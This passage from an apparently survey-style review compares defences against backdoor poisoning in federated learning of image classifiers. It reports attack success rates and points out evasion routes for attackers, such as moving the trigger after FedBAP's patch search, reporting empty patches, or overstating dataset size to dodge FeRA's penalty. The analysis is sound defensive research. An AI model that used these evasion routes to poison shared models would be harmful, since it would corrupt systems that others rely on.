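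FeRA removed the backdoors almost completely at Dir(0.2). At Dir(0.1), three attacks succeeded 13% to 19% of the time, while the other five stayed below 6%. Like older detectors, FeRA weakens mainly when label skew goes from mild to severe, but its failures are much less serious than theirs.

These tests were fairly easy for the defence. The model had trained for 2,000 rounds before the attacks began, only 10% of clients were malicious, and the attacks lasted 100 rounds. FeRA's performance also depends on which layer it examines. When it combined an early, a middle and the second-to-last layer, one attack succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 1.35% when it used the second-to-last layer alone. FeRA was also weaker on the small networks often used for digit recognition, where attacks succeeded 4% to 15% of the time.

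On CIFAR-10, an attacker reached 10.9% when it shortened its updates, turned them partly towards the honest direction and gradually increased the poisoning. The model's main accuracy was 92.3%, so the data were probably even or only mildly skewed. The attacker also did not try to exploit the gap between FeRA's two tests. A client whose outputs vary slightly more than the median is too variable for the first test to catch and not variable enough for the second.

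*FedBAP* takes a different approach and doesn't try to identify malicious clients. Its defence makes honest clients train against an imitation of the trigger:

1. Halfway through training, each client searches for the smallest patch that makes the global model give one fixed label to its images. A backdoored model should need only a very small patch for the attacker's label.
2. The server averages the locations of these patches across clients and keeps the pixels with an average of at least 0.5.
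3. Each client designs a pattern for that area that disturbs the model's internal outputs as much as possible.
4. In later rounds, clients add this pattern to their images and train the model to give the correct labels anyway. The server strengthens this training when its effect fades.

In effect, the defence gives honest clients examples that contradict the backdoor, which they would otherwise lack when the trigger is artificial. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average attack success over the last 20 rounds was below 3% for all three attacks, though it reached 12.1% in one round. These tests used mild label skew, 0.9 on a scale where 1 is an even split. For one simple attack, success also stayed low at the more uneven setting of 0.5. With 40% of clients malicious, attack success remained under 6%, but the researchers had strengthened the defence for the two more sophisticated attacks, and an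 operator would not know which attack to prepare for.

The search takes a lot of computation. A client makes 100 passes over its data for each possible label, or 1,000 passes for CIFAR-10's ten labels, while its ordinary training in the paper's setting totals about 40. Under a simple attack, main accuracy was about four points higher than with undefended training, but clients also did ten extra passes of patch training per round, so the gain may come from the additional training.

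*FedBAP* includes no attacker who knows the defence. The clients search for the patch location only once, so such an attacker could move the trigger afterwards. Malicious clients could also report empty patches. If they made up 40% of clients, a pixel would remain after averaging only if at least 83% of honest clients had chosen it. A patch search also cannot find a trigger that is a natural feature, such as a green car.

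### Letting clients keep part of the model

Much of the disagreement between honest clients comes from forcing one model to fit all of them. Toso and colleagues avoid this by letting each client keep its own final layer. The server applies a robust rule only to the shared lower layers, which turn an image into useful features.

They tested this with 50 honest and five malicious clients per round, applying mixing before either Krum or the trimmed mean. Each client had data from two classes in CIFAR-10 or one writer in FEMNIST. The table shows percent accuracy on clients' own test data under the mimic attack.

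| Dataset | Rule after mixing | One shared model | Own final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 46.4 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 47.2 | 88.5 |
| FEMNIST | Krum | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 70.7 | 92.5 |

The CIFAR-10 gain of about 42 points overstates the benefit for security. A client with two classes only has to tell those two apart, which guessing would get right 50% of the time, while the shared model has to choose among ten. Personal layers would therefore have raised accuracy a lot without any attack. The FEMNIST comparison is more informative, since a writer typically produces many characters. With personal layers, accuracy there stayed near 90% even with only ten honest clients to five malicious ones, while the single shared model did much worse as the number of honest clients fell.

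Both attacks in these experiments were untargeted, and a backdoor could still survive in the shared layers. If those layers give an image with the trigger the same features as a real frog, the final layer of any honest client that has frogs will label the image "frog". A client that has only cats and dogs would be unlikely to give that label. With two of ten classes per client, only a fifth of clients would have the target class, so label skew would protect most clients from this backdoor.

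Experiments on backdoors in personalised models give mixed results. Tan and colleagues' DoBlock, which never averages the parts of the model that predict labels, kept attack success below 3% across very different image domains. Lai and colleagues still found some attack success with the personalised method MetaFed. *Lurking in the Shadows* (2024), cited in *Defending the Edge*, presents a stealthy backdoor attack designed for personalised training. Personal layers are a good way to reduce disagreement between honest clients, but they aren't a reliable defence against backdoors.

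### How the defences compare

The table compares what each defence needs and what its designers tested. The secure aggregation column is inferred from how each method works.

| Defence | Skew tested | Clean data on the server | Compatible with secure aggregation | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucketing | Label | None | Possibly, within each bucket | Proof for overall loss |
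| Mixing | Label, writers | None | No | Proof for overall loss |
| BoBa | Label | Optional, 60 images | No | Two tested |
| FLBuff | Label, noise, quantity | Small set, may be public | No | One tested |
| FeRA | Label | 64 images | No | One tested |
| FedBAP | Label | None | Yes, in principle | None tested |
| Own final layers | Label, writers | None | No | Proof for overall loss |

None of these tests included honest clients with wrong labels. BoBa would probably treat such a client as malicious. It groups clients by their labels, not their images, so a clinic that records melanomas as moles would join the mole cluster, where its update would look unusual. FedBAP doesn't evaluate individual clients, so a mislabelling client would keep its full influence, and its wrong labels would also enter the patch training.

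Only the FLBuff paper tests quantity skew on its own. Dirichlet splits also vary the amount of data per client, but BoBa's tests gave every client the same amount. FeRA weights updates by reported dataset size, so an attacker can easily get round its penalty by overstating how much data it has. A flagged attacker that claims ten times its true amount gets the same weight as an honest client with the same true amount of data. Capping reported sizes would limit this.

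Server data is less of an obstacle for these defences than for older remedies. Zawad and colleagues' retraining method used a dataset a tenth the size of the training set, while FeRA needs 64 images, which don't have to match the task. When CIFAR-100 images replaced CIFAR-10 images, one attack's success rate rose only from 1.35% to 3.64%. FLBuff also performed almost as well when public datasets replaced its auxiliary data, though its server needs examples of malicious updates to train on as well.

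Most of the defences need to see individual updates. Bucketing needs only the average of each bucket, so clients could run secure aggregation within buckets, though this would reveal averages of two or three updates. FedBAP needs only averages of updates, losses and patch locations. BoBa is the hardest to reconcile with privacy because it is designed to infer which classes each client has.

The reported success rates are a poor basis for choosing between the four backdoor defences. None of the four papers tested any of the other three defences, and their results for the older defences they have in common differ widely. For example, on unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, attack success against FLAME was 5.1% in a test by Lyu and colleagues, 11.8% in *Defending the Edge* and 93.4% in *FedBAP*. The tests that produced the 5.1% and 93.4% results used the same basic attack, and the one with the higher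 result had half the share of malicious clients.
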